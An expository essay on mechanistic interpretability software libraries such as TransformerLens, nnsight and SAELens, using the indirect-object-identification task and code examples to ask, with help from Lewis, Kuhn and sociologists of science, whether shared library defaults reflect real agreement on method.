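# Interpretability Software Libraries as De Facto Methodological Standards

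## What the libraries do and who builds them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network, usually a language model, arrives at its output by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Ordinary software for running these models returns only the output, so people in the field have written libraries that expose the intermediate numbers. A user loads a model, gives it a sentence, and can then read or overwrite what the model computes at each stage. TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene, SAELens and circuit-tracer are among the best known, and all are free to download. Their developers had to decide which internal quantities get names, whether to adjust a model's weights on loading, and how to score an experiment, and users who keep the default settings adopt those decisions.

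### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small and familiar, each vector has 768 numbers. An activation is any vector or matrix the model computes between input and output.

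The vector at each token position is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so if the stream is x and the output is y, the next layer receives x + y. The final stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output, which is why researchers can talk about what one component contributed.

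Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and those before it, then adds a linear transformation of the weighted average of their vectors to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Researchers number both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. The other main components, the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on one position at a time. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each attention layer and each MLP. This subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.

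After the last layer and one more normalisation, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities of the next token, so a token whose logit is D higher than another's is e^D times as likely.

### The running example

An English speaker would complete the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because they wanted to explain one complete behaviour of a real language model. They generated sentences, such as one ending "John gave a drink to", from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

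Wang and colleagues' main score was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. Four years later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" beat "John", even if some third word beat both. A stricter count or a different set of sentences could explain the lower figure.

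A person could solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and saying the other. Wang and colleagues argued that the model does something similar with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use that signal to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. A subset of components said to carry out a task is called a circuit. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads, other heads that normally do little unexpectedly took over the copying. The researchers named these backup name mover heads.

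### Reading an activation and changing one

A library gives the user hook points, which are named places in the model where a small piece of the user's code can run. The simplest code saves a copy of the activation without changing the model. A researcher can use this to check, for example, how strongly attention head 9.9 attends from the last word of the prompt to "Mary".

A known weakness of reading activations is that they can contain information the model doesn't use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed this in *pyvene* with sentences in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the gender from activations, and it scored 100% at almost every component they tried. They also trained an intervention that swapped part of an activation between sentences to test whether the pronoun changed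 with it, and this had an effect at far fewer components.

An intervention is any replacement or edit of an activation while the model runs. If the aim is to remove a component's contribution, researchers speak of ablation, and they may put in zeros, an average, or a value from another input. Activation patching is the version that matters most in what follows. *PatchLens* (2026), a description for non-specialists, sets it out as three runs with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and the same layout works for IOI:

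1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and save the output of head 9.9 at the last position.
2. Run it on "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", where the right answer is "John", and record the logits.
3. Run the second prompt again, but put in the saved output of head 9.9 in place of the one the model computes.

If "Mary" gains on "John" in the third run, the head's output carries enough information to push the model towards "Mary". If nothing changes, the conclusion in *PatchLens* is that the information was elsewhere. The backup heads make that second conclusion less certain, since a component can matter in normal operation and still show no effect when another one compensates for the change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for the technique: interchange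 intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis.

### From one company's tool to a family of libraries

None of this strictly requires a special library, because PyTorch, the framework in which most of these models run, already lets a programmer attach a function (a "hook") to part of a network. This becomes harder when a model is too large for one machine. Anthropic, an AI company, had such models and built an internal tool called Garçon. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each model came with a list of named "probe points". Users could attach a function to any of these points to save the activation there or replace it before the model continued. The implementation took about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. The team soon used it for essentially all of its interpretability work, even on small models that didn't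 need it, partly because the interface was the same across models. The code was closely tied to Anthropic's own models, and the company published a description of the tool but not the code.

Neel Nanda, one of the contributors, then left the company to do independent research. He writes on the TransformerLens project page that he "got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" and wrote his own library, whose core features were heavily influenced by Garçon's interface. The library was first called EasyTransformer and was renamed TransformerLens in 2022. The code for the IOI paper is in a repository called Easy-Transformer, which belongs to Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where most of that paper's authors worked. The field's favourite example and its best-known library were therefore developed alongside each other, and the library's tutorials still include a replication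 of the IOI work.

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls TransformerLens a key practical tool, and *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes it as widely used. These are informed impressions, since neither passage gives a count of users.

Most later libraries were built to provide something their developers found missing. Wu and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to share interventions, so pyvene users write each one as a configuration (which layer, which component, what kind of change) that can be saved and published with the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) wanted to make larger models easier to study. *NNsight and NDIF* surveys 184 interpretability papers and reports that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the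 best open models did far better. Their library, nnsight, records an experiment as a graph of operations, which the user can run locally or send to NDIF, a shared service that keeps very large models loaded.

A library can reimplement a model by copying the trained weights into its own transformer code, or wrap it by running the original code and attaching access points to that. The original code usually comes from HuggingFace, the main distributor of open models. TransformerLens reimplemented models until version 3.0. By then, according to Larson (2026) in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the work of rewriting every new architecture had become its users' biggest complaint. nnsight wraps models but keeps the names HuggingFace gave each model's parts. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, added a thin layer over nnsight that makes those names uniform across models.

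A second group of tools deals with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, in the hope that each feature means something a person can recognise. TransformerLens briefly had code for this, but Meyer's *TransformerLens 2.0* reports its removal and refers users to SAELens, a library for training and analysing such autoencoders. The website Neuronpedia displays the results. *Announcing Neuronpedia* says the site began by collecting volunteers' explanations of single neurons before it turned to autoencoders. The site now offers a search over more than 50 million features and other vectors. The library circuit-tracer draws attribution graphs, diagrams of how features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues wrote it during a fellowship at Anthropic (*circuit-tracer*, 2025).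 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced it together with a Neuronpedia page where anyone can make a graph without writing code.

| Tool | Makers | First release or paper | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda; later maintainers Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson | 2022 | Reads and changes activations under uniform names | Version 3.0 since April 2026; wraps HuggingFace models, 50+ architecture families |
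| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, with Decode Research | By 2023; open source since March 2025 | Hosts features, graphs and steering online | Active; released interp-engine, its own engine for running experiments, in August 2026 |
| pyvene | Stanford University and the Pr(Ai)²R Group | 2024 | Describes interventions as shareable configurations | Bayat Makou and colleagues list it among the field's intervention libraries |
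| nnsight | Researchers mainly at Northeastern University | 2024 (paper) | Wraps PyTorch models; runs experiments locally or on NDIF | The layer beneath nnterp and MURANO; optional in circuit-tracer |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong, David Chanin | 2024 | Trains and analyses sparse autoencoders | Bloom and Chanin maintain it; MURANO uses it |
| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with Anthropic staff | May 2025 | Computes attribution graphs and tests them by intervention | An April 2026 Neuronpedia post covers circuit tracing with attention |
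| nnterp | Clément Dumas | 2025 | Gives nnsight models uniform names and tests them on loading | MURANO uses it to load models |

The tools are less separate than they look in the table. circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default. MURANO, which chains the steps of an experiment into one pipeline, is built on nnterp. nnterp is built on nnsight, which usually loads a HuggingFace model. The developers overlap too. Nanda worked on Garçon before he wrote TransformerLens. Bloom is cited with Nanda for TransformerLens, is listed first among SAELens's authors, helped direct Neuronpedia in its early days, and asked Meyer to take over TransformerLens. Two papers that use different libraries may therefore still share a good deal of code and reflect some of the same developers' habits.

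### Standards by use and standards by decision

At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a committee drafts a standard, national members vote on it, and ISO publishes it as a numbered document, separate from any product, that anyone can check a product against. A de facto standard becomes usual because people adopt it, without any organization agreeing on it or imposing it. PDF was a de facto standard before it became a formal one. Adobe introduced it as its own file format in 1993, and it was already in use nearly everywhere when ISO adopted it in 2008.

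Interpretability libraries owe their position to adoption, though their developers like to use the word "standard". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set out to define a "technical standard" for access to a model's internals, Dumas offers a "standardized interface", and Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* presents interp-engine as "standardized". In each case, one team has designed a uniform interface and hopes that others will adopt it.

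The maintainers of TransformerLens change its defaults by whatever procedure they think best. Until April 2026, the library altered a model's weights on loading unless the user disabled this. Version 3.0 leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks otherwise, and introduces new names for the hook points. Larson announced both changes in a release post, gave a command that restores the old treatment of the weights, and promised a user survey in the following weeks. This is a reasonable way to run a software project, but many studies had relied on the old defaults.

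Common code still has scientific value. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain in *CircuitKIT* that researchers have to combine separate implementations to study a circuit, which makes methods hard to compare. Some findings also hold when researchers use a different library. Using nnsight and nnterp, Bayat Makou and colleagues patched GPT-2 small's heads on IOI and found the same three name movers at the top that Wang and colleagues had reported. However, when they replaced the output of all three heads with an average, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, where one might expect it to collapse. Backup heads could explain this. A researcher who had tried only the second test might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

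Both tests are ordinary practice, and a library can run either one, but it cannot determine which test a claim about a circuit should rest on. Thousands of experiments may use the same functions because researchers have considered the alternatives and think these are right, or because the functions were available, worked, and came with a tutorial. Shared code therefore may not show agreement on method.

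## How agreement on method differs from a shared convention

Suppose two researchers both score their IOI experiments by the logit difference. One chose it after comparing several scores and concluding that it suited her question, while the other copied it from a tutorial. Their papers look alike, and anyone counting published methods would record the two as agreeing. The difference would become visible only if something changed, for example if most of their colleagues switched to another score. Philosophers and sociologists studied such cases in other sciences long before interpretability libraries existed, and they disagree about what sustains a common practice.

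### Doing what others do

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) tries to explain how people come to follow "conventions that we did not create by agreeing and that we cannot describe". It starts from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and all gain by doing so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two people want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Each person's only reason to choose one restaurant over the other is that they expect their companion to be there.

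Lewis called a regularity in a group's behaviour a convention if five conditions hold:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, as long as at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, if at least all but one followed it.

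The conditions must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

The fifth condition is the useful one for software. A library's names for its hook points easily satisfy it, since any consistent set of names would do and each user wants the names that appear in colleagues' code. In ablation, by contrast, whether an average is a better replacement than zeros depends on the model and the question, and zeros wouldn't become the better choice just because everybody used them. Researchers still have some reason to follow the majority, because results obtained with the same setting are easier to compare. A common setting can therefore be partly a convention and partly a judgement. Simons and Zollman, and later O'Connor, also treat the arbitrariness of a convention as a matter of degree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia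 of Philosophy.

A convention can also be a poor one. If meeting at Fabio's were worth 2 to each person and meeting at Luigi's were worth 1, two people who always met at Luigi's would still satisfy Lewis's conditions. Neither could do better by switching alone, because whoever switched would drop from 1 to 0. Economists call this lock-in when it lasts. If a library's settings are conventions of this kind, we should expect users to keep them while their colleagues do, change them when their colleagues do, and offer little defence of them beyond the fact that others use them. Someone who had kept TransformerLens's old treatment of the weights purely by convention would accept the version 3.0 default once colleagues had done so.

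Critics have questioned nearly every part of Lewis's definition, and two of their objections bear on libraries. Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people expect conformity and reproach those who depart from it. So a reviewer who asks why a paper doesn't use the usual metric may be enforcing a convention, and the question is poor evidence that anyone has compared the metrics. Tyler Burge denied that people must know of an alternative to be following a convention. He imagined an isolated society whose members follow a convention in speaking their language, even though they believe it is the only possible one. Newcomers to TransformerLens who didn't know that it altered the weights were in a similar position.

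### Learning from solved problems

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists share something more substantial than a convention but less explicit than a set of rules. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described a community's paradigms as including the solved problems that recur in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises. He later called these solved problems exemplars. Students work through them and model new problems on them. A student of Newtonian dynamics learns what "force" and "mass" mean more by solving problems than by reading definitions.

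Kuhn argued that scientists can agree that Newton or Lavoisier solved a group of problems and still disagree, sometimes without noticing, about what makes the solutions good. He took the idea from Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people use the word "game" without difficulty even though no set of attributes applies to all games and only games.

Kuhn was not entirely consistent about this. In *The Route to Normal Science*, an early chapter of the same book, he wrote that researchers with shared paradigms "are committed to the same rules and standards for scientific practice". Three chapters later he held that a paradigm can guide research even if no full set of rules exists. One could reconcile the passages by saying that scientists show the commitment in what they do, though they may be unable to state it. But then an outsider who knows which exemplar a field shares still doesn't know its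 rules.

IOI is a good candidate for an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Newcomers replicate it with the library's tutorial and then try the same steps on another task. If Kuhn is right, they will share a sense of what a finished circuit analysis looks like, but give different accounts of what makes one valid, or no account at all.

Such differences can stay hidden for a long time. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, and the physicist said no because it has no molecular spectrum. Interpretability researchers could disagree in the same way about whether the name mover heads matter for IOI. Patching and ablation gave Bayat Makou and colleagues opposite impressions, so a researcher who learned the subject through patching might call the heads essential,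 while one who learned it through ablation might call them dispensable.

Kuhn also thought that scientists rarely argue about methods while their exemplars are secure. Before a field has a paradigm, such arguments are frequent and tend to produce rival schools instead of agreement. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that people often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic". If that description is right, several schools with different ideas of a good explanation could be using the same popular library.

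### Cooperating without consensus

Researchers may be able to work together without agreeing at all. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about evolution and the environment. The amateur naturalists who collected for him enjoyed camping and wanted to preserve California's wildlife. Trappers wanted money for skins, and the university wanted prestige. All of them contributed to one collection without settling their differences.

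A strict set of methods helped make this possible. Collectors had to record each specimen's habitat and time of capture in a standard-format notebook. They could do this without knowing any evolutionary theory, and professionals could then analyse the records. "Standardizing methods is different from standardizing theory," Star and Griesemer write, because the instructions covered how to do the work but not why.

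The museum also depended on what they call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for different groups to adapt to their own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. California was one, since conservationists saw nature to protect and Grinnell saw a natural laboratory. Groups use such an object loosely when they share it, but define it more tightly in their own work. In the later paper *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that readers had concentrated on the flexibility and neglected this movement between loose and tight use. A circuit fits the fuller description well, because researchers can share a list of attention heads under that name, and each team then sets its own threshold, metric and ablation value.

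The museum case suggests that interpretability researchers with incompatible ideas of what a circuit is could use the same library productively for years. The library's popularity would show that they can exchange code and data, but not that its methods are neutral. Grinnell designed his protocols to capture the information he needed for his own theories, so the collectors gathered data for those theories without holding them. A library's users may likewise produce data in a form that suits its developer's view of how models work.

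Joan Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) describes a closer bond between technique and theory. American laboratories adopted the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes (oncogenes) together with the recombinant DNA techniques for testing it. Fujimura calls the combination a package, a set of "conventions for action" that leaves less to discretion and to trial and error. It appealed to scientists who had to publish before their grants ran out, because it gave them problems they could expect to finish.

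The US National Institutes of Health introduced a category for oncogene projects in 1983 and recorded 54 that year, worth $5.5 million. In 1987 it recorded 648, worth $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling of work that would earlier have gone under another heading. But Fujimura also drew on interviews and laboratory observations, and concluded that by 1984 researchers were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

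Sparse autoencoders look like a package in this sense. Anyone who trains one with SAELens has to assume, at least for that project, that describing an activation as a sum of a few learned directions is worthwhile. Activation patching requires its users to assume much less. If Fujimura's case is a guide, a tool like sparse autoencoders should spread quickly once it offers publishable projects, and some people who adopt it for the software will come to accept the theory. The number of people who accept the theory would then be weak evidence that it is true.

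Fujimura returned to the comparison between packages and boundary objects in a 1992 chapter of Pickering's *Science as Practice and Culture*. The two cases conflict on whether a technique can spread without its theory. The museum's notebooks did not change the collectors' beliefs, whereas the oncogene package led many people to redefine cancer as a disease of DNA. Both could be true of software, because one library can contain functions of each kind. The museum is also a problem for Lewis, because his third condition requires roughly the same preferences, and a trapper selling a skin wanted something quite different from a zoologist studying it.

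### When agreement counts as evidence

Why researchers use the same method is a separate question from whether their results are right. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt addressed the second question in a 1981 essay on robustness. He called a result robust if several independent means of detecting or deriving it agree. Independence matters because methods that share a faulty assumption can all go wrong together, and their agreement then gives false confidence.

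Suppose two methods each give a wrong answer in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1% of cases. If every error comes from code they share, both are wrong in 10% of cases, and running the second method adds nothing.

When a hundred papers reach the same conclusion with one library, that conclusion may therefore deserve only a little more confidence than it did after the first few. Repeating a calculation doesn't help much either, because the same code run on the same weights should give the same number even if the code contains a mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that experiments on neural networks are perfectly reproducible, unlike most experiments in the natural sciences. Bayat Makou and colleagues' patching result on the name movers is better evidence, since they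 used different software from Wang and colleagues. Both teams studied the same trained weights because those weights were what they were trying to explain.

Wimsatt's standard is in tension with Kuhn's. When researchers all learn from the same exemplar, they understand one another's work more easily but are also more likely to make the same mistake.

### Can shared practice be a form of agreement?

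The best argument that a shared convention can amount to agreement on method starts from Kuhn. If agreement on method required researchers to state and defend their rules, hardly any mature science would have it. Scientists show their agreement in what they accept as a finished analysis, what they reject as an error and what they ask for in review. Open-source software strengthens the argument because anyone can read the code, change a default or publish a rival library, and several people have done so. The philosopher John Locke thought that a tacit agreement exists when nobody has made an explicit one but matters stand as though they had. Users who could easily object to a setting but don't might seem to have agreed to it in this way.

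Much of this is right, and it would be a mistake to dismiss a setting merely because its users can't state a justification for it. But the scientists Kuhn describes agree that somebody has solved a problem, whereas people can run a function without making any such judgement. Kuhn also argued that someone who builds a device to measure the wavelength of light must show from optical theory that its readings are wavelengths, or colleagues may conclude that the builder has measured nothing. A circuit score needs a similar argument connecting the number to a claim about the model.

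A lack of debate about method is also hard to interpret. Kuhn warned that when scientists don't debate what makes a solution legitimate, we are tempted to suppose that they know the answer, when they may just find the question irrelevant to their work. People also can't tacitly agree to a choice they don't know exists, and many users of TransformerLens before version 3.0 may never have noticed that it altered the weights.

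Shared practice can reasonably be considered agreement if users would recognise a wrong setting and object to it, but only a shared habit if they wouldn't notice.

### What philosophers ask of explanations in interpretability

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) attribute interpretability's limited progress to the lack of a universal way to evaluate explanations. They cite two teams who analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced apparently valid explanations with contradictory mechanisms. Without criteria for choosing between such explanations, researchers may fall back on personal preference. Philosophers who study the field might be expected to notice a strong tacit agreement about method if there were one, so this diagnosis is some evidence that there isn't.

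Their remedy is a list of explanatory virtues drawn from four traditions in the philosophy of science. One, from the physicist David Deutsch, is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They count an explanation E as hard to vary if no small edit to it raises the score log P(x|E) − k(E), where P(x|E) is the probability E gives to the observed data x and k(E) measures E's complexity. They also find that current methods often neglect simplicity and unification (the ability to connect separate observations).

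In *A Mathematical Philosophy*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. They separate behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps match the model's activations too. Wang and colleagues' measure for the IOI circuit tests behavioural faithfulness. A researcher could accept all four conditions and still not know whether to ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros or with an average.

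Philosophers also disagree about what a correct explanation would be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's behaviour has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structures. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

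This dispute affects how to interpret a conflict between two library settings. If there is a single correct explanation, at least one of two contradictory results must be wrong. On the pluralist view, researchers may be answering different questions with the two settings, and making everyone use the same one could lose information. But pluralism doesn't justify using a default without examining it, because researchers have to know which question a setting lets them answer before claiming that it suits their purpose.

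Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. By "reproducible" they mean that an interpretation has to hold on different inputs, not only when the same experiment is rerun. In their example, all the doctors in a translation model's training data are male, and there are no other men. A neuron that is active for these sentences could represent "doctor" or "male", and more sentences of the same kind would not settle which. The interpretation has to be tested on other inputs, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. Rerunning an experiment with a library's standard prompts would not resolve this kind of ambiguity.

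### Four tests for a common setting

These accounts suggest four tests for whether a common library setting reflects agreement on method, though none offers one ready-made. Each test applies to a single setting, such as the value that replaces an ablated activation.

1. Users can give reasons for the setting. The reasons should concern the model or the research question, for example that zeros may give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. "Everyone uses it" is a reason for keeping a convention. Kuhn's work suggests caution about a failure here, since skilled researchers are often bad at stating their standards. Asking them to spot a misuse may be fairer than asking for a principle.

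2. The choice survives a change of library. Suppose that researchers move from TransformerLens to nnsight and take the trouble to restore a setting by hand. They evidently care about it, although they may only want to compare new results with old ones. If the setting changes whenever the software does, they were probably following the software.

3. Papers that share a library also share settings. If they don't, the library has given its users a common tool without a common method, much as the museum gave its contributors a common collection without a common purpose. If they do, the uniformity could come from agreement or from a default that nobody examined, and only the users' reasons or their behaviour elsewhere can separate the two.

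4. Independent implementations give the same result. The code must be separate at the step in question, so two interfaces to the same patching function don't count. A match is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one developer's code. A mismatch doesn't by itself identify the faulty implementation, and the two may turn out to measure different things.

Reasons, persistence and uniformity are facts about researchers, so they don't show whether different implementations produce matching results. A field could agree on a setting that gives misleading answers, for reasons everyone can state. Researchers could also keep a sound setting out of habit alone, and independent code would then reproduce their results even though they had never agreed on the method.

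## How libraries name and expose the inside of a model

To ablate head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, a researcher has to tell the software which numbers to overwrite. PyTorch builds a network out of modules, pieces of code that take an input and return an output, and users can attach a function only where data enters or leaves a module. HuggingFace's GPT-2 code computes all 12 heads of a layer inside a single attention module, so no module returns the output of head 9.9 alone. TransformerLens, nnsight and nnterp each get around this differently, and their designs affect how much users need to know about a model's code and whether they find out when they have made a mistake.

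### HookPoints in TransformerLens

The developers of TransformerLens created extra places to attach functions by putting a HookPoint at each position they wanted to expose. A HookPoint is an identity module (it returns its input unchanged) with a string name. When an activation passes through it, PyTorch calls any function the user has attached there. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a function that returns nothing leaves the activation as it was, and one that returns a tensor (an array of numbers) of the same shape replaces it. Users can therefore read, ablate or patch an activation in the same way, changing only the function they attach.

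The name needed for head 9.9 is `blocks.9.attn.hook_z`. Each head in GPT-2 small reduces the 768 numbers at a position to 64 before it averages over positions, and z is the field's letter for the averages. The model then multiplies z by an output matrix to get back to 768 numbers. This code sets the head's z to zero for an IOI prompt:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

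prompt = "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for"
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)

def ablate(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 9, :] = 0
    return z

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, prepend_bos=False,
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.9.attn.hook_z", ablate)],
)
```

The four indices in `z[:, :, 9, :]` stand for the prompt, the position, the head and the 64 numbers, so the line zeroes head 9 at every position. The call to `enable_compatibility_mode` enables the library's older hook names and, with `no_processing=True`, leaves the weights unchanged. The setting `prepend_bos=False` stops TransformerLens from putting a beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt. By default, the library adds this token even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position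 as a resting state, according to a comment in its source code.

`run_with_hooks` detaches the function after the run. A function attached with the lower-level `add_hook` stays until the user removes it, so a user who forgets will run the next "clean" prompt with the head still ablated.

### Intervention graphs in nnsight

nnsight adds no identity modules. It wraps every module the model already has, so that the user can read or overwrite the module's input and output under the name it has in HuggingFace's code. The same ablation looks like this:

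```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel("openai-community/gpt2")

with model.trace(prompt):
    model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj.input[:, :, 576:640] = 0
    out = model.output.save()

logits = out["logits"]
```

The `c_proj` module applies the output matrix. Its input holds the z of all 12 heads side by side, 12 × 64 = 768 numbers, and head 9 starts at index 9 × 64 = 576. The user has to know all of this, because a wrong slice such as `570:634` would ablate parts of heads 8 and 9 without causing an error.

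The two lines inside the `with` block look like ordinary Python, but Python doesn't execute them in the ordinary way. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, nnsight first records them as an intervention graph. The model itself is a graph with nodes for values (V) and nodes for operations (A). The user's code adds its own values V′ and operations A′, and two kinds of edge connect them to the model:

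- A getter carries a value from the model to an operation in the user's code. The set of getters is G ⊆ V × A′.
- A setter carries a value from the user's code back to one of the model's operations. The set of setters is S ⊆ V′ × A.

In the ablation, a getter carries the 768 numbers to an operation that zeroes 64 of them, and a setter carries the result to `c_proj`. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a user can't use a value from layer 10 to change layer 3 in the same run, because layer 10 depends on layer 3.

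Recording an experiment lets nnsight save it as a text file and send it elsewhere. Adding `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, which runs many users' experiments on one copy of a model. Anthropic's Garçon needed a separate copy for each user because it let them attach arbitrary code, which made sharing a model unsafe. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, remote runs were faster than local ones for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

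NNsight's guide describes a different mechanism from the one in the paper. The library takes the user's code out of the `with` block and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. The user still writes much the same code, but must request values in roughly the order the model computes them.

### Uniform names in nnterp

Code written for nnsight doesn't transfer easily between models, because HuggingFace's names for the same parts differ. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. Dumas solved this in nnterp by giving nnsight a dictionary of replacement names for each kind of model. The layers become `layers`, the attention module becomes `self_attn`, and the original names keep working. A user can then write `layers_output[5]` to read or replace the residual stream after the sixth layer of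 any supported model.

nnterp has no uniform name for the output of a single head. Dumas lists access to the heads' queries, keys and values, and to the activations inside the MLPs, as future work. To ablate head 9.9, an nnterp user writes almost the same line as an nnsight user and still has to know about `c_proj`.

### What one call returns

One call to `run_with_cache` in TransformerLens returns a dictionary with the residual stream before and after each layer, the attention patterns, which are the weights each head assigns to each position, and each head's `z`, which is the sum of its value vectors multiplied by those weights. Users don't have to find where the model's code computes them.

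Other quantities have names but are available only when the user turns on a setting. One is the full 768-number vector that each head adds to the residual stream. Storing it for 12 heads takes 12 × 768 numbers per position in every layer, 12 times as many as storing z. The maintainers warn in TransformerLens' *model_bridge.bridge module* that this can easily use up a GPU's memory. A second setting gives each head separate copies of the residual stream for its queries, keys and values. Without it, a researcher who changes the input to a head changes where the head attends as well as what it copies.

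Values outside TransformerLens's short list of named ones take more work to reach, but the library graphpatch shows why a short list is useful. graphpatch can record or patch any intermediate tensor in a PyTorch model without changes to the model's code. Its documentation gives the example of patching `transformer.h_17.mlp.act.mul_3`, a multiplication inside the activation function of the eighteenth layer's MLP. The developers concede that the precise location of an intervention can be hard to find. TransformerLens's developers have already chosen which values to name, which saves time for users who would have made the same choices. Users who would have chosen differently may not notice that a choice was made.

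### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

Developers can easily add HookPoints in the middle of a computation if they write the model's code themselves, as those of TransformerLens did before version 3.0. Dumas objects that reimplementation introduces "numerical mismatch with the original models", and Larson calls any divergence from HuggingFace's version "a latent source of bugs", but neither gives a measurement. According to the TransformerLens source code, two of HuggingFace's implementations of attention, eager and sdpa, give results that differ by about 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic. If that is a difference in logits, it is negligible beside the average of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues found on IOI. Mismatches of this size come from the order in which the computer adds numbers, and wrapping the original model doesn't remove them. A mistake in a reimplementation could cause a much larger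 mismatch, and without published comparisons it is hard to know how often users of the older versions met one.

Reimplementation also made models slower to load. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 6 for nnsight, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights to its own format. Once the model was loaded, activation patching took a third of a second with either library.

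Wrapping exposes researchers to changes in HuggingFace's code. The clearest case is version 4.54 of HuggingFace's transformers library, which changed what a layer of a Llama or Qwen model returns. Before version 4.54, a layer returned a tuple whose first item was the tensor of activations. Since then, it has returned the tensor itself. According to Dumas, this "caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments", though he doesn't say how many.

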